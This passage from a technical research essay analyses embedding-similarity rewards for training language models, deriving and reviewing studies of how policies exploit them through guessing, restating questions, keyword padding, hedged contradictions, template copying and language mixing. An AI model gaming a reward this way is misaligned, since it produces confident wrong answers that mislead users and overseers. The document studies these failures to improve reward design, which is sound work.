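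The derivation also shows how much the policy can gain by writing an average answer. If it writes like a typical expert, its answer is a random draw from the plausible references, and its expected score is μ · μ, or ‖μ‖². A text whose embedding points exactly along μ would have an expected score of ‖μ‖, which is higher because ‖μ‖ is below 1. If pairs of plausible references have an average cosine of 0.81, the expert-like answer scores 0.81 on average and the central one 0.90. The difference of 0.09 is more than twice the amount by which a wrong fact lowers the score in the toy model. There may be no readable text with exactly that embedding, but answers whose embeddings are closer to the direction of μ still score higher.

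The reward does not favour falsehood as such. If the policy can determine that a bridge opened in 1932, every plausible reference gives 1932 and μ includes the date at full strength. If the policy assigns a probability of 70% to 1932 and 30% to 1952, the part of μ that separates the two dates shrinks to 40% of full size (0.7 − 0.3). The best answer still names 1932, but the date now affects the score less, while phrasing common to both versions matters as much as before.

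Dividing by the standard deviation gives some plausible references more weight than others, so μ is only roughly their unweighted average. If training repeats the same prompts many times, the policy can also learn the particular reference for each one and no longer need to average, though only for prompts in the training set.

### Choosing the most central translation

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) translated between English and German. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose the one most similar on average to the others, which served as plausible references. One of the metrics was COMET, which embeds the source text, the translation and the reference, and passes the embeddings through a small network trained on human ratings.

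COMET sometimes chose a translation with a wrong number or name even though most of the 100 samples had it right. In one German sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but the chosen translation gave the year as 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers by hand and found genuine errors in 4.4% of them with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, metrics that compare words or characters. The error rates were 7.2% for one version of COMET and 16.6% for another.

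They also measured the effect of individual errors by making small changes to a human translation and scoring it against the samples again. Changes to numbers lowered the COMET score by 0.037 on average, changes to names by 0.068, and the same kinds of change to ordinary nouns by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence, both presumably correct, differed by an average of 0.111 in either direction, about three times the effect of a wrong number.

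When Amrhein and Sennrich scored against human references instead of samples, the penalty for every error rose, but it was still much smaller for numbers (0.068) than for nouns (0.360). The poor quality of the samples was therefore probably not the only cause of the gap.

This study is probably the closest published parallel to the argument here, since its program optimizes an embedding-based score against references that the translator has no access to. But COMET is not a cosine similarity, the study covers one pair of languages, and the program only selected among finished translations. Training can go further because it changes which answers the policy produces.

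### Ways to raise the score, and what limits them

Guessing is the simplest exploit. In the toy model, suppose "I don't know" has a w of 0.30 and an s of 0, so it earns 0.294. A guess phrased like the reference, with a w of 0.85, earns 0.853 if it is right and 0.813 if it is wrong. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.817 on average. The policy does better by guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right, because declining to answer loses the topic match, which adds far more to the reward than a correct fact does.

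The penalty depends on the refusal's wording, though, rather than its honesty. "It is not known whether ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy" keeps most of the words of a likely reference and would lose much less. In the toy model, a refusal earns as much reward as a guess that is certain to be wrong once the refusal's w reaches 0.83. References that say when something is unknown would also help, provided the policy can tell which questions have them.

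Restating the question raises the similarity score because the reference usually repeats much of the question. An answer that begins "Scurvy results from" already has the reference's subject and verb. In a variant of their deliberately uneven search test, Fayyaz and colleagues added a plausible but false answer to the documents that repeated the name in the question. The search models ranked these documents above the ones with the true answer every time, so repeating the right name can still help when the answer is false.

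Restating the question can raise the score only so far, because the reference answer also contains information that the question doesn't. Adding any candidate of the right type, such as a vitamin when the question asks for one, will usually bring the answer closer to the reference. A policy that learns to restate questions is therefore likely to learn to add a guess as well. Repetition also has limited benefit because it adds length. In the search tests, extra mentions of the name raised the score, but longer documents scored lower.

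A policy can also fill its answer with words that references on the subject tend to contain. For a question about a drug, these might be "dose", "side effects" and "consult your doctor". Suppose the answer has embedding a and the extra text has embedding k. Adding a little of the extra text changes the cosine in proportion to

k · b − (a · b)(a · k)

Suppose an answer has a cosine of 0.80 with the reference, and some extra text has a cosine of 0.50 with the answer. Adding the text helps only if its cosine with the reference is above 0.40, the product of those two values. As the answer's embedding approaches the reference's, the text's cosine with the reference approaches this product and the gain disappears. Keywords therefore help most when the answer is poor, and more with long references that cover many subtopics than with short ones.

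In *Topic-Preserving Synthetic News Generation*, Mosallanezhad, Shu and Liu (2020) rewarded a news-writing program for staying on topic. They compared embeddings instead of exact words so that the program would not simply pick words from the topic. This may well stop literal copying, but related words also have similar embeddings. In an experiment in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model got around an embedding check by adding random text superficially related to the prompt.

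The easiest way for the policy to gain reward is probably to copy the references' template. If one team wrote all the references, the references may share an opening phrase, a length, a tone and a closing caution. These features are part of μ for every prompt, so the policy can learn them once and use them everywhere. But once all the answers in a group follow the template, it no longer affects their advantages. Copying the template does little harm by itself, and some developers want their model to adopt the house style. It becomes a problem when the template includes a claim, such as an opening "Yes".

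A policy that is unsure of the answer could also assert several possibilities at once. If a statement and its denial have a cosine of 0.96 and are equally likely to be the reference, picking one scores 0.98 on average. A response whose embedding lay halfway between them would score √0.98, or about 0.99, whichever was correct. With ten equally likely surnames and a cosine of 0.90 between any two versions of the answer, a guess scores 0.91 on average, and a response whose embedding matched the average of all ten would score about 0.95.

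Real text can't average ten sentences without using more words. A list of ten surnames is much longer than a reference with one, and the extra length may easily lower the cosine by more than the 0.04 the list could gain. Rewards that count matches don't penalize length in this way. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model named many emotions because every extra word raised its chance of a match, until the developers added a length penalty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar excess of critiques under a reward for covering the human ones. With a cosine reward, a model is more likely to write a short sentence that hedges between both answers, such as "Ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy for some women but not for others."

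### Why the reward might still teach facts

A near-copy of the reference with a wrong number can outrank a correct answer in other words, even though the reference itself has the highest possible score, a cosine of 1. Better training should bring answers closer to this correct maximum, but that doesn't help much because the program compares only the answers that the policy has sampled, and the maximum doesn't determine how lower-scoring answers rank.

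COMET also does better in a controlled test than in real use. In an evaluation that Amrhein and Sennrich cite, it usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. It still selected translations with wrong numbers from their samples. They explain that a real pool rarely contains a perfect translation alongside variants with only one difference.

The more serious objection is that differences in wording are noise that averages out over many answers. A right answer gets an extra 0.04 every time, while its phrasing is sometimes better and sometimes worse than that of the wrong answers. In the toy model with a standard deviation of 0.05 in w, the average gap reaches twice its standard error with a dozen right and a dozen wrong answers. A run like Greenblatt's, with eight answers per prompt on each pass, would produce 40 answers per prompt in total, which should be enough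 to detect the right answers' advantage.

So if wording is independent of correctness, this objection holds, and a reward that looks useless on a single group can still teach facts. But the encoder must be sensitive to the error. At the bottom of Frias's range, where the gap is 0.0009, the same calculation gives about 24,000 answers of each kind. What the policy learns from each answer also matters. The cause of scurvy comes up in only 40 of the 12,000 answers in such a run, while the references' template affects all of them. Learning a general habit, such as checking a calculation before answering, could improve accuracy on many prompts at once, but learning most individual facts doesn't.

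*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation in group normalization helps when rewards are reliable, but magnifies noise when scores are noisy and close together. In its experiment with a trained reward model, leaving out the division raised the win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, after correcting for answer length. Leaving it out made little difference with exact pass/fail rewards for mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks.

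The division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this weight for pass/fail rewards. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, the weight on a further improvement is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99. With cosine rewards, the division likewise gives more weight to groups whose answers have nearly the same score.

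That boost can favour accuracy late in training. Suppose the policy has settled on one phrasing, so that every answer in a group has a w of 0.95, and two of four answers are right. The right answers get a reward of 0.951 and an advantage of +1, while the wrong ones get 0.911 and −1. These are the same advantages a perfect grader would give. The fact dominates like this only if w varies by clearly less than 0.02 within the group and the policy still produces some right answers. Earlier steps may have made right answers rare if they were phrased differently.

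Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can also limit the damage. With a penalty of strength β on the raw reward, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a meaningless list of keywords scores 0.1 above a normal answer but has a starting probability of 10⁻³⁰. With β at 0.01, the higher score raises the list's probability relative to the normal answer's by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the list's probability remains negligible. A related theoretical result in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) is that misjudging an answer hardly matters if the policy is very unlikely to produce it at the start.

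A fluent wrong answer, by contrast, may already have 30% or 50% of the probability under the starting model, so the penalty protects it as much as it protects the right answer. If a right and a wrong answer start out equally likely, β is 0.04 and both are equally well worded, the right answer ends up with 73% of the probability they share. If the right answer's w is 0.08 lower, it ends up with 28%. Group normalization would change these figures by rescaling the rewards, but not which answer gains.

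### When training is slow and when it goes wrong

Averaged over many answers to a prompt, the lead of right answers over wrong ones in the toy model is

0.04 + 0.98Δ

where Δ is the average w of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. If Δ is zero or positive, training favours the right answer, and wording only adds noise. If Δ lies between −0.041 and zero, training still goes the right way but more slowly. Below −0.041 it favours the wrong answer, and more data only makes the policy learn the error more reliably. In the four-answer group above, Δ is −0.065 and the lead is −0.024.

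Short factual answers will often have a positive Δ. When the reference is just "Ascorbic acid", an answer that names the right substance also matches nearly all of the wording. The reward then works much like an ordinary check of the answer, and its main fault is giving too much credit to near misses.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a policy can shift probability toward answers with a mediocre reward and stay there for an arbitrarily long time, even when other answers score higher. A wrong answer that earns 0.91 where the right one earns 0.95 could well have this effect, especially if the policy starts out producing the wrong one far more often. A developer with a fixed budget might then end the run while the policy still favors the wrong answer.

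In some fairly ordinary situations, the reward systematically favors the wording of wrong answers. A question may contain a common misconception, and an answer that agrees with it will reuse more of the question's words than one that corrects it. The policy may also give the right quantity in different units from the reference, or add a necessary qualification that a brief reference leaves out.

Accuracy and wording can also compete directly. If answers have a length limit, a sentence spent working out the right dose leaves less room for the phrases that reference answers usually contain. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing a goal that omits something of value, in a world with limited resources, eventually drives total value arbitrarily low. An encoder that ignores a certain kind of error fits that description fairly well,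 because the reward then omits that kind of accuracy altogether. Giving accuracy a small weight is better than giving it none, but may not prevent this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which optimization can still end in catastrophe by people's own standard, even when the goal includes everything they care about. Both results are about unlimited optimization, so they are little guide to how far a training run of ordinary length would get.

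An uneven mix of verdicts in the dataset can train a policy to give wrong answers even without any competition for space. Suppose nine in ten references say that a drug is safe in late pregnancy, nearly always in the same words, and the policy is unreliable at identifying the exceptions. Answering "safe" every time is 90% accurate and fits the usual wording perfectly. Learning all the exceptions would add 0.04 to the reward on one prompt in ten, or 0.004 per prompt on average. The policy rarely writes warnings, so it may word them less like the reference. If this lowers w by 0.05, a correct warning scores below the false reassurance even when the drug is dangerous.

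## What happened when models were trained on similarity scores

Several groups have trained models on embedding similarity, and the models usually improved on the measures the researchers chose. But most of these runs combined cosine similarity with some kind of exact check, and in several the researchers measured success with another similarity score. Both choices make it hard to tell what the models learned from cosine similarity itself.

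### Explanations for a medical entrance exam

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam and explain its answers. Each question came with a tutor's explanation, which served as the reference. They first gave the model ordinary training on textbooks and worked examples, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per question. The reward was the sum of four parts. The first took the cosine between the model's explanation and the tutor's, subtracted the model's cosine with the average explanation (the correction described earlier), and multiplied the result by 4. The other three were one point for the right option, one point for the required tags, and a reward for writing out some reasoning first. A Qwen3 encoder with 600 million parameters produced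 the embeddings.

For comparison, Pappone and colleagues replaced the similarity part with either ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, or a score from a language model judge, and kept the other three parts. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs, without being told which system had written them.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 1554.4 |
| Cosine and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
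| ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| Model judge | 1480.6 |
| Baseline model | 1466.8 |

On the usual Elo scale, the cosine run's 47-point lead over the ROUGE-L run means it would win about 57% of comparisons, and its 74-point lead over the judge run means it would win about 60%. Its 12-point lead over the mixed-reward run corresponds to only about 52%, which is weak evidence for Pappone and colleagues' conclusion that adding word overlap does harm.

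In a separate comparison, accuracy hardly differed between the runs. The cosine run chose the right option 58.1% of the time, and the ROUGE-L and judge runs 58.0%. Training with the cosine therefore produced explanations that the judges preferred, with no detectable gain in correct answers. This is unsurprising, since all three runs gave the same point for the right option. After the scaling by 4, an error that lowers the cosine by 0.04 lowers the reward by about 0.16, while a wrong option lowers it by a full point. The exact check probably kept accuracy from falling, but Pappone and colleagues ran no version without it. Ordinary training had already raised accuracy above the baseline's 46.5%, so it's unclear how much the reinforcement learning added.

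When all six answers choose the same option, the exact check has no effect, and the similarity of the explanations determines most of the update. If that option is wrong, the explanation most similar to the tutor's still gets the largest advantage. This could help, since the tutor argues for the right option, or it could teach the model to attach the tutor's phrases to a wrong conclusion.

Choosing the right option doesn't guarantee a sound explanation either. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, models chose the better of two responses and gave reasons, and 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with flawed reasons. Models can also guess correctly on an exam question with only a handful of options. The judges in the exam study looked for logic, clarity, completeness and focus, but the study reports no count of false statements in the explanations, so its result is good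 evidence about their style but weak evidence about their factual accuracy.

### Questions about medical images

A second study did find more correct answers after adding a similarity reward. In *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about medical images. They compared the model's whole chain of reasoning with a reference chain, sentence by sentence.

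Their program embeds every reasoning step and the final answer with all-mpnet-base-v2. It then aligns the model's sequence with the reference sequence by dynamic time warping, which keeps both in order but lets one step match several steps in the other sequence. The reward for similarity is e^(−d), where d is the smallest total distance of any alignment, divided by the number of reference steps. The program adds one point if the answer matches exactly and one if the formatting is correct.

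The distance between two steps is Euclidean, but for vectors of length one it equals √(2 − 2cos), so it ranks steps exactly as the cosine does. In the earlier example, the denial had a cosine of 0.96 and the faithful rewording had 0.88. If nine other steps match perfectly, the denial lowers the reward by about 0.03 and the rewording lowers it by about 0.05. The alignment keeps a step from being averaged with unrelated ones, but the rewording still loses more reward than the denial.

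| Benchmark | Accuracy with exact match | Accuracy with similarity added |
|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 0.664 | 0.710 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.613 | 0.641 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.665 | 0.676 |
| SLAKE | 0.771 | 0.817 |
| VQA-MED | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| OmniMedVQA | 0.522 | 0.557 |
| Mean | 0.659 | 0.689 |

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, though the gain on VQA-RAD is within the noise. This is the best evidence among these studies that a similarity reward can make answers more accurate and not just teach style. One likely reason is that many of the questions have short or yes/no answers, so exact match often gives all the sampled answers the same score, while the similarity of the reasoning still ranks them. The reference chains also describe the image before giving an answer, and a model that learns to do the same may simply make better use of the image.

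The result is harder to apply to a cosine-only reward, because the main comparison always pairs the similarity with exact match. Accuracy also covers only the final answer. Two vision-language models wrote the reference chains, and DeepSeek-R1, a text model that can't see the images, discarded the steps it judged wrong. One published example describes the lower part of the right lung as displaced and then concludes that the right upper lobe has herniated. A model that repeated this description would get the maximum similarity score for it.

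### Radiology reports without an exact check

Of these studies, *SDR*, from the same group, comes closest to training on cosine alone. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models to write chest X-ray reports. A report is mostly a list of findings whose order means little, so they embedded each sentence separately, again with all-mpnet-base-v2, and compared the two sets of vectors. The only other part of the reward was a point for correct formatting.

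The reward is based on a distance between sentences, ½(1 − cos), and has two versions. The Chamfer version measures the distance from each generated sentence to its nearest reference sentence, and from each reference sentence to its nearest generated sentence. It averages the distances in each direction, takes the mean of the two averages, and subtracts the result from 1. The Hausdorff version instead subtracts the largest of those nearest distances from 1, so the worst-matched sentence determines the whole score.

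Both versions depend on how the encoder handles "No pleural effusion". The calculation below assumes that this is one of five reference sentences and that a generated report copies the other four exactly. It also assumes a cosine of 0.90 between the sentence and its denial, roughly what Chiang and colleagues measured for negation with encoders of this family. The assumed cosine is 0.70 for a correct rewording and 0.40 for the nearest unrelated sentence.

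| What the report does with the fifth finding | Chamfer reward | Hausdorff reward |
|---|---|---|
| States that there is an effusion | 0.990 | 0.95 |
| States that there is one and that there is none | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| States correctly that the pleural spaces are clear | 0.970 | 0.85 |
| Leaves it out | 0.970 | 0.70 |

With these values, a false effusion scores higher than not mentioning effusion and higher than a correct rewording, and a report that contradicts itself scores highest of the four under Chamfer. Gulluk and colleagues suggest that the Hausdorff version penalizes contradictory observations. It does avoid diluting the error across the report, so the false effusion lowers the score by 0.05 instead of 0.01. But the score depends only on the worst match, so if another sentence in the report is a free rewording with a distance of 0.15, the false effusion doesn't lower the score.

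The training results were less alarming than this arithmetic. The study is more informative than most because it includes two measures of clinical content. CheXbert F1 compares the conditions that the two reports describe, using a program that assigns standard labels. RadGraph F1 compares findings, body parts and the relations between them, so it is more sensitive to detail. Averaged over the three models, the Chamfer reward raised RadGraph F1 for the Findings section from 0.234 to 0.254 on one dataset and from 0.202 to 0.218 on the other. CheXbert F1 barely changed on the second dataset, going from 0.495 to 0.498.

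The two measures often diverged in individual runs, as the first three of these rows show. BERTScore, in the second column, measures similarity by comparing the embeddings of individual tokens.

| Run | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, ReXGradient Findings, Chamfer | 0.339 → 0.367 | 0.247 → 0.224 | 0.705 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, ReXGradient Impression, Chamfer | 0.324 → 0.336 | 0.224 → 0.160 | 0.755 → 0.778 |
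| Qwen3-VL-2B, MIMIC-CXR Impression, Hausdorff | 0.337 → 0.342 | 0.219 → 0.147 | 0.616 → 0.640 |
| Gemma3-4B, ReXGradient Findings, Chamfer | 0.315 → 0.341 | 0.220 → 0.257 | 0.670 → 0.690 |

In the second and third rows, RadGraph F1 fell by about 30% while both other scores rose. The reports apparently still named the right conditions but matched the references less well on the details. A reward that captures the topic of a sentence better than its details would probably produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. For the Impression section of MIMIC-CXR, a crude reward for exactly matching the reference gave all three models their highest RadGraph F1 and lowest CheXbert F1, so the two measures can evidently disagree for reasons unrelated to embeddings.

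As reported in these headline results, neither measure distinguishes a wrongly affirmed finding from a missed one. A rise in CheXbert F1 makes it unlikely that false effusions became much more common overall, because they would lower the score. But it doesn't show whether their share of all errors rose or fell.

The trained model's reports also seem to have become very uniform. After Chamfer training on ReXGradient, Qwen3-VL-4B's Findings scores varied by 0.000 across five random seeds on all four headline measures, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 after training on the format reward alone. Choosing the best of five sampled reports improved BERTScore by 8.6% for the format-only model but did not improve it for the Chamfer model, presumably because its five reports were almost the same. These scores don't show whether the model found one good report for each image or writes similar reports for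 many images.

To choose among sampled reports, Gulluk and colleagues compared each candidate with 5,000 reports from the training set and kept the one whose embeddings lay closest to them. This favours the most typical report, and the selection step used neither the image nor its reference report. It still raised CheXbert F1, a score for clinical content, from 0.522 to 0.619 for Mistral-Small with a plain prompt, and from 0.695 to 0.716 for GPT-4o mini. These figures somewhat overstate the gain because they are the best results from many combinations of distance and averaging. Ordinary findings are common, so a typical report can score better on such measures, much as a central answer scores better on cosine similarity when the reference is hidden.

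### Tibetan translation and headlines

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a cosine reward to improve a four-billion-parameter model's Tibetan. They adapted an encoder by contrastive training on Chinese sentences and their Tibetan translations. This procedure does not specifically train the encoder to separate a statement from its negation.

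The researchers first trained the model on 5,000 examples with supervised learning, then used the reward to train it for one pass over the remaining data. The similarity part of the reward was 0 for cosines up to a threshold τ and 1.5 × (cos − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. They set τ near the similarity the model had reached after the supervised stage. A second part of the reward gave one point if the output stayed in one script. They trained the comparison model on the full dataset with ordinary supervised learning.

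| Measure | Supervised start | Cosine reward | Full supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU-4 | 0.395 | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation, similarity | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-L | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines, similarity | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.650 |

A language model acting as judge preferred the supervised translations in 59.2% of cases and the cosine-trained ones in 33.5%. For headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, it preferred the cosine-trained model's output by 51.2% to 35.1%. The cosine-trained translator also retained more of its ability in Chinese, scoring 46.97 on a reading test compared with 41.82 after full supervised training. Zhang and colleagues emphasize this advantage, but it is probably due largely to smaller updates, since their learning rate for reinforcement learning was 40 times lower than for supervised training.

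The similarity rows are the most useful for judging exploitation. These scores probably come from the same encoder as the reward. If so, supervised training reached a higher cosine than training on the cosine did, and the policy was still far from the highest reward available. It had barely begun to optimize the score and had little opportunity to exploit the score's faults, so the absence of obvious damage here is weak evidence of what would happen in a longer run.

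Zhang and colleagues report one form of reward hacking, in which the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one output when there was no script check. A multilingual encoder places translations close together, so a Chinese phrase inside a Tibetan sentence should lower the similarity score only slightly. The mixing is a plausible exploit of a true sentence-embedding cosine, and it would be the closest case in this literature to the one at issue.

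However, the results do not fit this explanation well. In the only run without the script check, which combined the cosine with BLEU, similarity fell from 0.559 at the start of training to 0.231 at the end. With the script check added, the same combination reached 0.618. If mixing languages had raised the cosine, similarity should have stayed high without the check. That run may have broken down for some other reason, or the reported similarity may not match what the reward measured during training. Zhang and colleagues give convincing evidence that the model needed the script check, but weaker evidence that it had found a loophole in the cosine.

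None of their measures counts negations, numbers or names. Much of the translation data consists of image descriptions, in which errors in colour or in the number of people would be easy to count.

### When the reward rises and the answers don't improve

The clearest sign of trouble comes from BERTScore, a metric related to sentence-embedding cosine similarity. It embeds every token of both texts, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the cosines of these matches. Because it doesn't reduce an answer to one vector, an inserted "not" has its own vector to match. But it still rewards resemblance to a reference. Pappone and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which BERTScore did better than ROUGE as a reward for training summarizers.

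In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with embedding similarity as the reward, on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. They compared this reward with ROUGE-L and with PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on quality ratings, which takes the reference and the answer together as input. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, clarity, concision and completeness.

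| Training | Mean rating, 1.5B model | Rated 4 or 5 | Mean rating, 3B model | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 3.21 | 38.9% | 3.59 | 53.2% |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 6.5% | 3.49 | 47.9% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 8.8% | 3.37 | 40.7% |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 65.4% | 3.98 | 70.7% |
| Supervised on the references | 2.57 | 14.6% | 2.59 | 14.1% |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse. The share of its answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 49.2% to 0.9% on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The larger model changed less. Its BERTScore reward rose by 0.25 during training, while GPT-4's rating fell slightly and the rating from human annotators barely moved, from 3.21 to 3.23. This fits the definition of reward hacking given earlier.

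BERTScore's failure to detect errors may not have been the cause. A simpler explanation is that the references were poor. Many came from Reddit or from an older language model, and imitating them makes an already well-trained model worse. Supervised training on the same references (last row of the table) lowered the small model's rating by nearly as much, to 2.57, and lowered the larger model's even further. Any developer who uses an embedding reward faces the same problem, and improving the encoder won't solve it, because even a perfect measure of similarity to a poor reference would do the same damage.

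As the annotators described them, the BERTScore answers resemble the central answer discussed earlier. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, models trained on BERTScore or ROUGE-L tended to define each one in general terms without categorizing anything. Generic definitions of the right subjects would match many plausible references fairly well. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the reward varied too little to guide the model. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show which one applies.

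The human ratings need some caution too. Four of the researchers rated the responses to 150 prompts, with the model names hidden. PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three datasets, which range from 3.5 to 3.6, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The same study gives a reason to distrust language models as judges. Its fourth reward was a general reward model that scores answers without a reference. Training the 3B model on it increased the average answer length from 194 words to 710. GPT-4 gave these answers 3.99, the highest rating of any trained model, while the human annotators gave them 2.55. The judged preferences in the exam and headline experiments could have a similar but smaller bias.

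### General meaning at the expense of details

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) directly measured what happens to names and numbers when training rewards general meaning. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from one of the internal vectors that another language model computed while processing that text. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text, scored them, and trained the model to prefer a high-scoring one over a low-scoring one.

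They tried several scores. For the gist score, one language model answered a question about the text's main idea using only the reconstruction, and another graded the answer against the original. The detail score worked the same way, but with a question about a specific fact. A third score, calculated without a language model, was an F1 score for how well the proper nouns and numbers in the reconstruction matched those in the original. It penalizes both missing and invented items.

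| Score used in training | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Gist only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| Detail only | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.219 |
| Names and numbers only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| All three, weighted 35/35/30 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

Rewarding the gist improved it by 11 percentage points and even helped with questions about details, but the match on names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.201. The reconstructions either lost correct names and numbers or added wrong ones. Giving names and numbers 30% of the weight reversed most of that drop but modestly lowered the gist score.

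This reward is quite different from a cosine because language models did the scoring and could in principle have caught a wrong name. A cosine that gives little weight to such details would probably have at least as large an effect, but nobody has shown this with the same set-up. The closest comparison is Amrhein and Sennrich's translation study, in which choosing translations by an embedding-based metric produced more wrong numbers than choosing them by word overlap. That study involved no training, so the two studies support different parts of the argument.

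Repeated rounds of training made the trade-off sharper. After four rounds with the mixed score, Zhao and colleagues tested one of their models on one-sentence summaries of patients, which were unlike its training data. It recovered the patient's main complaint 51% of the time, up from 38%. But it gave the right sex only 70% of the time, down from 96%, and the right age to within two years 27% of the time, down from 49%. A model that sees no text also gets the sex right 70% of the time, so the reconstructions had in effect stopped conveying the patient's sex. On the ordinary test texts, the share of outputs that were at least half repeated phrases rose from under 1% to 28%, even as the gist and detail scores kept improving.

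A score can also do very well on a fixed test and still fail in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tests several ways of comparing a model's critique with a human one, all using a language model instead of embeddings. On 49 labelled critiques, the most accurate measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, which agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time. But the researchers trained with F1, which also penalizes extra points, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking. They also gave no credit for a good critique unless the model's final choice was right. The 49 critiques came from models that had not been trained on recall, so they contained few attempts to exploit it. Testing a cosine grader on answers from before training has the same limitation, even if the grader ranks them well.

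## What contrastive training with hard negatives repairs

Most of the groups that trained models on similarity scores used off-the-shelf encoders, which had learned mainly to recognize a shared topic. An obvious repair is to train the encoder further on the distinctions it neglects. In contrastive training, a developer can pair a text with versions that deny its claim or get a number or name wrong, and train the encoder to place their embeddings farther from the original's. Researchers call these versions hard negatives because they closely resemble the original.

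Contrastive training with hard negatives works well for negation on tests that resemble the training data. It helps with some other errors more than others, and at least one encoder trained this way became less sensitive to wrong names.

### One sentence and three comparisons

Take an anchor text with embedding a, a paraphrase p and negatives n₁ to n_K. The usual contrastive loss is

L = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / (e^(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(cos(a, nⱼ)/τ)) ]

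where τ is the temperature. The loss is close to zero when the paraphrase makes up nearly all of the denominator. Training pushes each negative away with a strength equal to its share of the denominator divided by τ.

Suppose the anchor is "Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C" and τ is 0.05, the default in the Sentence Transformers library, which several of the studies below used. The cosines in this example are invented.

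| Text | Cosine with anchor | Share without the denial | Share with the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who eat too little ascorbic acid get scurvy. | 0.80 | almost 1 | 0.05 |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 0.10 | 0.0000008 | 0.00000004 |
| Scurvy does not result from a lack of vitamin C. | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |

When the bridge sentence is the only negative, the encoder can identify the paraphrase by topic alone, and the loss is about 0.0000008. Adding the denial raises the loss to about 3.05. If we ignore the rescaling to length one, the update then moves the anchor's embedding roughly in the direction p − n, where p and n are the embeddings of the paraphrase and the denial. Both sentences are about scurvy and vitamin C, so the topic largely cancels in the subtraction, leaving the differences in polarity and wording. The encoder therefore learns to give more weight to "not" and less to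 the choice of words, and both changes would help a grader.

The temperature determines how strongly training concentrates on the closest negative. At a temperature of 1, the bridge sentence would still make up 19% of the denominator and the denial only 44%. *FAST-MEL* (2026), a system that matches names to database entries, learns the temperature along with its other parameters.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares hard negatives with random ones. It trains encoders to compare a language model's answers, as part of estimating how uncertain the model is. The hard negatives are incorrect answers to the same question as the anchor, and the random negatives are answers to other questions.

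| Encoder training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.679 |
| Correct pairs only, no negatives | 0.650 |
| Random negatives | 0.705 |
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |

Hard negatives raised the AUROC by 0.080, about three times the gain from random negatives. The paper's explanation, like the worked example's, is that random negatives answer different questions, so topic is often enough to tell the answers apart.

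An encoder can also learn a shortcut for separating hard negatives. "Not" appears in a large share of denials, while each subject appears in only a few, so the encoder can lower the loss by moving every text that contains "not" in the same direction. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that hard negatives can teach models that match texts with images to shift embeddings in a generic way for negation, instead of rejecting the particular thing negated. Such an encoder would catch a missing "not" but could easily confuse "Ibuprofen is safe but naproxen is not" with "Naproxen is safe but ibuprofen is not", because both contain the same negation.

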